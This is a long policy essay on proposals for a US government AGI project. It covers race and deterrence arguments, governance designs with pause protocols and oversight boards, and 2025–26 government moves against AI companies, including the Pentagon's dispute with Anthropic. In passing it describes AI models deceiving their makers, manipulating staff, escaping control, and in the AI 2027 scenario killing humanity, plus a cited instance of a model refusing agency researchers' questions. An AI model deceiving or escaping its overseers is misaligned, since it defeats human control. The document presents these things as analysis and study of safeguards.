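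The argument's weakness is that it would justify a crash programme whatever the evidence showed. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which helped to justify a large military build-up. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. A government can also prepare for surprise by funding better intelligence, guarding model weights and controlling chip exports. These measures help if China is racing, and they do less damage than a race if it is not.

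Events since 2024 have weakened the case that America needed a Manhattan Project to stay ahead. At the end of November 2026 American companies still had the leading models without such a programme. The commissioners reported that month that the computing gap between America and China remained significant, mainly because of American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). They also reported that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had used such chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. China was clearly competing hard in AI, but it is still uncertain whether its leaders were aiming at AGI as the commissioners defined it.

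*Two Loops* gives a different reason to doubt that AI competition is a race to one finish line. It argues that open models, whose weights anyone can download, let Chinese manufacturers use AI with less computing power, and that their factories then produce data that rivals do not have. Controls on the computing power used for training might not prevent that advantage. An American AGI programme would not prevent it either, unless AGI arrived soon and made factory data unimportant.

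### Whether a national project speeds up the race

If China was not racing in 2024, a public American programme to win a race might have persuaded it to start. Hyperdimensional also warns that the United States might lose a contest of state mobilisation. Ball quoted Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, who thought that China could build a giant data centre in about six months near a power source such as the Three Gorges Dam and order its chips moved there, though it had not yet done so. The computing gap that the commissioners described two years later makes the danger look smaller, but electrical power is an American weakness, as Helberg also conceded.

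*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that appeared within months of the Commission's report, carries the objection further. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that the advocates of a race need. One is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational and understand this. From these assumptions they argue that a race would be self-defeating:

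1. If the United States seemed close to winning, China would expect to end up permanently at its mercy. It would then have reason to take great risks to prevent this, including war.
2. Each side would have less time for safety work, so the winner might build a system that it could not control and so gain no advantage.
3. If the winner did keep control, whoever commanded the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own citizens, and liberal democracy might not survive it.

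The last step of the argument answers Kuiken, who relied on American democracy to make American AGI safe. Katzke and Futerman argue that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be powerful enough to free the government from democratic restraint. The argument does not apply to someone who believes only that AGI would be very useful, like computers or electricity, but that person also lacks the main reason for a Manhattan Project.

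Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has reason to keep a promise of restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather both held back than win the race, and races only because it doubts the other will do the same. Ending the race therefore requires inspection and verification, so that each side has good reason to believe the other is holding back.

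Advocates of a race can reply that if American leaders are confident they could control superintelligence and use it well, they will prefer winning to mutual restraint, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma after all. The disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a victory would be. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about that, cooperation would be hard to achieve. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should take the first risk, although both had reason to fear a nuclear arms race.

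Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a similar conclusion about a national project by a different argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data and had defence contracts. None of them opposed American power. They argued that a state that saw a rival nearing sole control of superintelligence would spy on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, then attack the power or cooling of its data centres, and in the end might bomb them.

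Large data centres are hard to hide and even harder to defend, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of an attack on them already deters any state from seeking an AI monopoly. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, advocates of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence wrongly assume that rivals would accept lasting inferiority, or a risk of everyone's death, without acting to prevent it. They recommend that the United States instead rely on deterrence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthen its own economy and chip supply.

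This argument has weaknesses. The threat of sabotage deters a project only if rivals can tell how close it is to success, and better algorithms are much harder to see from outside than a new data centre. An attack on American soil could start a war, so China might hesitate until it was too late. The logic also applies to private companies, since a Chinese general who feared an American superintelligence would fear a privately owned one almost as much. But a programme that Congress had publicly told to race would cause more alarm than a company selling chatbots, because it would declare its purpose and bring the best targets into one project.

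Threats of sabotage are also, in a sense, a check on the project, and they are the only new outside check that the commissioners' plan would create. But a foreign military would use this check in its own interest and at the risk of war, and it would not protect Americans from their own government's misuse of AGI.

### What followed

The commissioners said they would take the proposal to lawmakers and officials, and in February 2025 Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up. Congress has not set up the programme.

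The Commission turned to other subjects the following year. Its 2025 report made 28 recommendations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. The top recommendation was to bring the offices that run export controls and sanctions into a single agency for economic statecraft. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes the report's large technology project, which was in quantum computing. The commissioners wanted a "quantum first" national goal for 2030, covering code-breaking and encryption, drug discovery and materials science, along with "significant funding" and a new institute for quantum software.

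AI remained important in the 2025 report, but mostly as a technology to keep from China. The commissioners wanted the Commerce Department to refuse licences for certain advanced chips. Companies could still supply other chips, but only by keeping them in data centres and renting them to Chinese customers, so that the companies could vet users and report suspicious activity. These proposals would slow China without giving the American government control of any AI model.

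The quantum goal was also better designed than the AGI programme, because it had a date and three fields in which anyone could look for results, while the AGI programme had no date and a contradictory definition. Both proposals rested on the belief that whoever leads in a technology gains a lasting advantage, and neither included much about who would restrain the leader.

The Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026. Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI programme to Axios, were now the Commission's chair and vice chair. The report has a chapter on how China uses data and another on its attempt to control AI "from wafer to weights", that is, from chip manufacturing to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commissioners made 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, with AI, chips and data security at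 the centre.

Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models. The chairmen were worried about cheap Chinese open-weight models, which American businesses already use widely. They compared these to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked, and which Congress later had to pay to remove. Their proposals were quite different from a Manhattan Project, and the first group, headed "Build the American Alternative", responds to the lack of a competitive American open-weight model at the price customers want.

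A secret national AGI project would do little about that problem, because a model that nobody outside the government can use does not replace one that thousands of companies have downloaded. The chairmen's conclusion that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models does support the case for secrecy. If so, American companies that sell access to their best systems are also helping their Chinese competitors, and a project that kept its strongest models to itself would help them less. It would also keep those models from American customers and from outside researchers who might find flaws in them.

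## Designs for a US government project with built-in checks

The commissioners did not say how an AGI project should be governed, but several other writers have tried to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, writing a few months earlier, expected existing US institutions to restrain the project. Later writers proposed new checks, such as a licensing board and a right for engineers to stop a training run. Their proposals are most detailed on preventing accidents, such as a model escaping its makers' control, and offer much less protection against officials who misuse a model that works as intended.

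### Aschenbrenner's case against private control

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking information, after he had criticised its security in an internal memo. That June he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called this a forecast, because he thought officials would never let a startup build superintelligence once they understood what it was. But he also thought they would be right, for four reasons:

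1. A chief executive who commanded superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. In a footnote he added that the executive would not even need the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them.
2. No private company could keep the model weights from Chinese spies. Only the government could vet and monitor the researchers closely enough and physically defend the data centres.
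3. Competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period. Someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months on ambiguous safety evidence, just as intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the weights. Aschenbrenner thought regulators would be too slow for such decisions.
4. Only a government could negotiate limits on the spread of superintelligence to other countries and enforce them.

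The second and third reasons support heavy government involvement more clearly than a government project. Soldiers can guard a company's data centre, and a law can give officials the power to delay its training runs. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the United States keeps its bomber and submarine designs secret although much of the supply chain is private and open. The reply concedes that governments would fight to lock everyone else out if AGI were a single powerful oracle and army that could do anything on command. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AGI will be a single decisive technology or a general one with some military uses. Aschenbrenner's first reason, about chief executives, also depends on AGI being decisive.

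His political forecasts have so far been less accurate than his technical ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions up to May 2026, found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on track. But the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. Some of his deadlines run to 2028.

### A contract, not a seizure

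Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with AI companies would probably resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, rather than a takeover by soldiers. The cloud providers, AI companies and government might form a joint venture, which the companies would join "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would keep military uses for itself, and once the danger had passed, companies would develop civilian ones, as Boeing built bombers before the 707 airliner.

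He conceded that this would give private companies an unusually large role in building a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a complete one. In a joint venture, company engineers would train the model and might well hold its weights. If they did, the chief executive whom Aschenbrenner fears could still get access to the system. Aschenbrenner does not say how the government would prevent this.

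### Whether existing institutions would restrain it

Aschenbrenner calls his case for government control Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-standing institutions. He argues that the constitution, the courts, Congress and officers' refusal of illegal orders have long restrained the American state. The armed forces could already kill most of the population or seize power, he writes, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. He says the special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

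A point in his own footnote weakens the Burkean argument. He says a chief executive could stage a coup without the staff because AI would have replaced them. But a president with the same system could do without many of the officers and officials whose refusal the argument relies on. Long experience shows that American institutions can restrain a government that needs a great many people to carry out its orders, but it is poor evidence that they could restrain one that doesn't.

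Congress would probably know more about the project than it did about the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, because nobody could hide trillions of dollars in larger bills. To avoid repeating that secrecy, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Senators could then reject bad candidates, but confirmation would give them little control over an official whose conduct got worse after taking office.

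Aschenbrenner mentions the courts only briefly. Judges act when somebody brings a case, and the people best placed to bring one would be working in a secure facility under constant monitoring, with restrictions on leaving their jobs. He wants those restrictions to keep out spies, but they would also make it harder for a researcher to tell a lawyer what the project was doing.

His last check is a coalition of democracies. He would bring in Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and other NATO members for their industry. The project would need what these partners supply, which would give them bargaining power. But he models the coalition on the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain's right of consent never stopped anything and lasted less than five years. If other countries, including some that are not democracies, gave up building superintelligence,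 he would offer them a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them with it, though they would have to take that promise largely on trust.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that he had worked out little of this. He was not confident that a government project would be competent, and he wrote that "scarcely any attention has gone into" figuring out how its checks and balances would work.

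### A nuclear-style chain of command

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, support many of Aschenbrenner's aims but have less faith than he does in existing institutions. They spent a year studying the problem and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue that the separation of powers was not designed for the amount of power superintelligence could bring. They warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might become more powerful than any leader in history, and that one person at a console could launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else's approval or knowledge.

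They started from the nuclear chain of command. Specialists told them that launch authority does not always begin with the president, because in some circumstances commanders hold it in advance, subject to further checks. An AI project could similarly let a few people make narrow, urgent decisions and send larger ones to somebody more answerable to voters.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, because a weapon's crew can decide little more than where to aim and whether to fire, while the operator of an AI system can type any instruction. Harris and Harris therefore want some way to validate instructions to the most dangerous models, though they don't say how it would work. They would also bar staff from using a system alone once it became persuasive enough to manipulate people.

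They thought the Department of Energy was the most likely owner, since it has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project from day to day. So the companies would run it, and the department would supervise security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command. The department's overseers would talk directly to the researchers, because company policy teams now filter what the government hears. Researchers would be required to report problems and legally protected when they did. A full-time ombudsman with technical expertise would assess the risk of losing control of the AI and have some authority over development.

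These are sensible defences against an accident that managers would prefer to ignore. They help less if the managers themselves are the danger, because the ombudsman reports to the project's leadership.

The Harrises' best advice is to put the checks in place before anyone needs them, because whoever controls a very capable system could use it to get around its overseers. They also want the project to be able to halt after a serious security breach, after evidence that superintelligence will be too hard to control, or when oversight is failing. But most of the design is still a list of questions. How many people must approve a major decision, and what counts as major? Who tests the loyalty of those in the chain? How can the project remove a compromised leader if someone could compromise the removal procedure too?

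They recognise that oversight takes time and that the project cannot tell many people its secrets. Their own strategy adds to the need for secrecy, because they want the project to help slow China's progress "by any means necessary". Much of the passage on how it would do this is blacked out in the published report. A project that also supports covert operations abroad has far more to hide from Congress and the courts than a research laboratory does. They argue, however, that public, democratic oversight would give America an advantage in winning allies, because China could not credibly offer it.

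### Seven safety features

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is the most detailed of these designs. She assumes that the US government has already brought AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. She conducted semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, then looked for precedents in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and intelligence. This method can show that an idea has support and has worked elsewhere, but not that it would work for AI, as she often acknowledges.

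She does not sort her seven features by the danger they address, but they divide roughly as follows.

| Feature | Main device | What it mostly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Compulsory reports on new capabilities, and a channel for dissent | Accidents |
| Pause protocols | Engineers can halt a training run | Accidents |
| Board oversight | Experts can refuse permission to train or use a model | Accidents |
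| Audit and risk monitoring | An inspector general, and a separate team that estimates risk | Accidents, and some abuse |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals, and plans for crises | War and needless racing, with one plan for a coup |
| Verification project | Technology for checking that states keep a treaty | A race between states |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems that do AI research | Accidents |

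**Information escalation.** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Hastings-Woodhouse would also loosen the legal test for protecting whistleblowers. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about an AI system that has not yet done anything.

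**Pause protocols.** An engineer who feared imminent danger could ask one designated colleague to stop a training run. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the line. The engineer's side might have to justify the halt to auditors and risk monitors within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. A spy could misuse the engineers' power to delay the project, but only briefly. The president could also order a halt.

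Teams would also need approval from a supermajority of the board at four kinds of checkpoint: before pre-training, after pre-training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the model gained access to new systems, data or computing power. Each time, they would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe.

**Board oversight.** Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts led by civilians. For appointments, she points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations about the government's nuclear weapons plants, whereas hers could refuse permission, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can for power stations.

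Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategic decisions about the use of AI to the rest of the government, partly to stop the board from becoming too powerful. This leaves a large gap, because the board would have no reason to object if officials used a reliable, fully controlled model to spy on their opponents. She acknowledges that safety and strategy overlap, and says in a footnote that concentration of power is beyond the scope of her report.

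**Audit and risk monitoring.** Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general to do the audits, like the one who oversaw spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction. Inspectors general can demand records and take disclosures from whistleblowers. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general would also cover it. That office reports its findings to Congress twice a year and then releases them to the public, without the parts that might harm national security. This feature does the most to prevent abuse of power, because it sends information outside the executive branch. Its effect would depend on what the officials under investigation could classify.

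**Geopolitics division.** This body would track how close China was to AGI. It would be separate from the teams building the American system, because they would have a motive to exaggerate the threat. It would also write plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, a theft of model weights, and a coup by people inside the project. The plan for responding to a coup might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a group of engineers or managers, but not if the plotters include the people who command the armed forces.

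**Verification project.** A national laboratory such as Sandia would develop ways to check that other states were keeping an agreement to limit AI, including chips that block forbidden computations. The work would need less secrecy than the main project, and the staff could work with foreigners, as the United States did in 1988 when it ran a joint experiment with the Soviet Union to test ways of monitoring nuclear explosions. The project would give the government a way out of a race, which the Commission's plan did not.

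**Automated research plan.** AI systems may soon do much of the project's research. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much they speed it up. The board would also approve red lines on how much authority the systems could have.

She believes nobody can yet write an adequate safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. That would be a problem for anyone who wants a national project in order to win a race. She accepts that the project would probably have to pause and thinks it should prepare to do so.

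### Secrecy and the oversight committee

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the secrecy most of these plans assume makes both accidents and abuses of power more likely. If only a small group knows about the most advanced system, few experts can find a flaw in its training, and those few share the same pressures and assumptions. The group also gains an enormous advantage over everyone else before anyone can object. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the most capable systems can do, what goals and rules their developers have tried to give them, and why the developers believe the systems are safe.

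A project could publish all this and still keep its weights and algorithms secret, so the fear of theft does not fully answer him. A better objection is that announcing that America was months away from superintelligence might provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. But secrecy could be dangerous too, since rivals who could not see the project's progress might assume the worst.

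Kokotajlo and four co-authors imagined a similar project in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published the same month. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, develops an AI system that deceives its makers. After a leak to a newspaper, Congress issues subpoenas, and officials and company executives form an oversight committee to decide whether to continue. The scenario then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in one and 6 to 4 to pause in the other, according to Knowt's study notes on *AI 2027*.

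In the first ending, the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the second, the government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who switch to systems whose written reasoning people can follow. This lets them catch dangerous aims as they emerge. They build a superintelligence that behaves as intended, but it answers to a committee of senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". In the story the officials mostly use that power well, but nobody outside the committee could have forced them to.

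*AI 2027* says that it is a prediction, not a recommendation, so it would be unfair to treat the committee as a proposal. But the second ending shows how a project can avoid an accident and still leave a handful of people in charge of everything. The outside researchers make the AI safer without gaining any say over its use. Congress steps in only because somebody leaked, and Kokotajlo's disclosure rules would remove the need for a leak.

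### What Barnett and Scher leave open

Barnett and Scher oppose a US National Project but expect that the government may start one anyway, so they ask how to make it less dangerous. They list seven ways it could fail, in roughly the order in which they might occur:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The race leads to war.
4. The project runs out of computing power, or AI stops improving.
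5. The AI turns out to have aims of its own, and people lose control of it.
6. Superintelligence doesn't give the United States a decisive advantage, for example because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
7. Governance fails.

The last item covers both someone using the AI to seize power and the government never using the superintelligence it built because it is so worried about abuse. Barnett and Scher count both as failures because the project's purpose is to dominate other countries' AI development. Checks are hard to design for such a project because it would succeed by using overwhelming power against people who had not consented to it. A check strong enough to stop a tyrant from doing that might also stop a well-meaning president.

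They ask what the project's leadership should look like, how to make sure that leaders take catastrophic risks seriously, and how outsiders could tell whether the project was keeping its commitments. They suggest whistleblowers and external verification as possible answers, and drills to test whether safety procedures work. They also ask whether the project could aim at one specific strategic capability instead of general superintelligence, which might require AI that is less dangerous.

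Barnett and Scher pay particular attention to how a project would stop. If it found its strategy too dangerous, it could turn to building the means for an international halt, but they don't know who should make that decision or what authority each person should have over it. They note that "those in power may have to give it up". The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design could refuse to train the next model, but it could not make the government abandon the goal.

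### An order to misuse a safe model

The designs generally rely on warnings from researchers, call for legal protection for those who speak up, and give Congress its main role at the start, when it provides money, passes a statute or confirms officials. They mostly address whether the AI will obey. Their gaps would show if the AI did obey and a president told the project to use it to monitor and discredit the opposition before an election.

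Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have no jurisdiction, because the model is technically safe. Her inspector general could investigate, but might not report until after the vote. Aschenbrenner would expect staff to refuse, which might work if the project still needed many of them. Under the Harrises' design, the order might require several signatures, but they do not say whose, or whether the president could dismiss all the signatories. From Kokotajlo's disclosures, the public would learn that the model could do such things, and perhaps that its rules forbade them, but not that somebody had changed the rules.

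A charter could partly address this by listing forbidden uses and requiring someone outside the executive branch to approve any change to the model's instructions. None of these writers specifies either measure, says who would physically hold the weights, or sets a date or event after which the project would have to give up its special powers. The Harrises want an economic "offramp" that would bring the technology to ordinary Americans, and Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to follow once the world is stable, but in both cases the people running the project would presumably decide when that happens.

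## How far the US government moved towards control of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

By the end of November 2026, the United States had not started the national AGI project that Aschenbrenner forecast. President Donald Trump's administration had instead found several smaller ways to influence frontier AI companies, including purchasing rules, an export order, early access to new models and proposals for the government to own shares in them. Officials mostly relied on laws Congress had written for other purposes or on voluntary deals.

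### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which set up the Genesis Mission. In the order, reproduced in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he wrote that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The programme is much narrower than that phrase suggests. Trump told the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to create an American Science and Security Platform, which would combine the supercomputers of the Energy Department's national laboratories with other computing resources and government data. Scientists would use it to train models for research and to run AI agents that test hypotheses. Tech Policy Press's *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology,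 critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, leads the programme overall, and Wright may hand its daily work to a senior political appointee.

Trump did not set a goal of building AGI, claim any company's model weights or bar anyone from training a model. He also did not define a budget, at a time when federal agencies were losing research money. A year earlier, the US-China Commission had asked for much more, including multiyear funding and the top priority rating for government orders.

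In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD together pledged more than $1 billion to the mission, according to iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). The government was expected to add about $100 million. The plan includes a regional computing network for more than 14 institutions in ten south-eastern states. It also includes Grid Defense, which would test advanced AI systems before government agencies adopt them. Each agency would keep its test criteria secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. The AI companies would still decide whether to deploy their systems.

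The Genesis Mission is therefore a public science programme that depends partly on frontier companies, not a takeover of them. Both its powers and the restraints on it are limited. Wright reports on progress to the president each year, and Congress can cut the Energy Department's funding. Corporate pledges slightly weaken Congress's control, since it cannot withdraw money it did not provide.

### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's refusal

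The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's Claude models under terms the company had loosened for national security work. The terms still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a later court opinion.

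On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

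During the dispute Hegseth also warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the Commission's proposed priority rating. His two threats conflicted, because a priority order would treat Claude as essential to the military, while the designation treated it as a danger to be removed. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

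The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting suppliers add their own rules. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and extra restrictions from a supplier might stop a system working in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He said the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a model they could not use for their work was a risk to the supply chain.

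But the department could have dealt with that problem by buying another company's model. The designation went further, because it also let officials stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. The prohibitions that Hegseth wanted removed restrained officials from misusing a reliable model, which Hastings-Woodhouse's safety board could not do. But the prohibitions applied only to Anthropic's model, and only while the company was willing to lose the business.

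### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. One, part of the federal law governing the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a system, add unwanted functions to it, take its data or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a different court.

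On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the adversary statute and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes her ruling as a finding that the government retaliated against the company for its public statements on AI policy.

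On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion about the risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* sets out the reasoning:

- The law requires no hostile intent, so a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm.
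- The way Anthropic trained Claude could limit what the military could do with it, even if the company could not reach the model after delivery.
- Hegseth had skipped steps that the law requires before an exclusion, but the error was harmless.
- He had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it spoke publicly about AI safety.

The two judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges also thought courts should read an ambiguous security law in the government's favour. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as the other statute, and everyone agreed that Anthropic had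 none.

The majority's reading of the law could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every AI developer decides how its model behaves and any usage policy limits a customer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A safety rule Anthropic adopts to prevent an accident would count as readily as one it adopts for political reasons.

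On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

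Anthropic's court victory brought limited relief. The government needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out of military contracts, and the company was still contesting Hegseth's decision more than eight months later. Anthropic survived because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. It listed its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company, or one that relied on the Pentagon, might have had to accept the new terms long before a judge ruled.

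### An order that switched off two models

While the case went on, the administration took on a role in deciding when companies could release their models. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements with several developers for access to models before release, according to EY. Trump planned to sign an order on the subject on 21 May, then pulled out. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to give federal agencies 30 days to review certain models. It does not require developers to get a licence or seek approval.

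Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals could have access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls covered "deemed exports", which include giving foreigners access to controlled technology inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

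The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew them after what he called an evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement. Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

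This was the closest the government came to stopping a frontier model, and officials did it by letter, without a vote in Congress or a judge's approval. Export law also makes such decisions hard to challenge afterwards, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the court review that other agency decisions receive. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but a case that took months would be of little use against an order that lasted weeks.

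The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant. OpenAI discussed its next models with officials before releasing them, and on 9 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth". He did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). The changes may well have made the models safer, but officials could equally have asked for changes that suited the administration, and outsiders could not tell which had happened.

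### Shares in the companies

The government was by then already a shareholder in dozens of companies. In August 2025 Trump called for the chipmaker Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take about 10 per cent of Intel. The Commerce Department's side of the deal was worth up to $8.9 billion, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, counted roughly 20 federal stakes by June 2026 and 41 by late November. Congress approved none of them, though it had approved the bank rescues of 2008.

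Altman suggested to Trump as early as 2025 that the government take a stake in AI companies, and the idea became a public argument in June 2026. On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats, so that the government could block decisions that might harm Americans. Three days later, Trump said that the public might become a partner in the companies, which "would be a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes the two proposals as a strange convergence. The most important difference between them is that Sanders wanted votes for the public as well as money, while Trump talked mainly about money.

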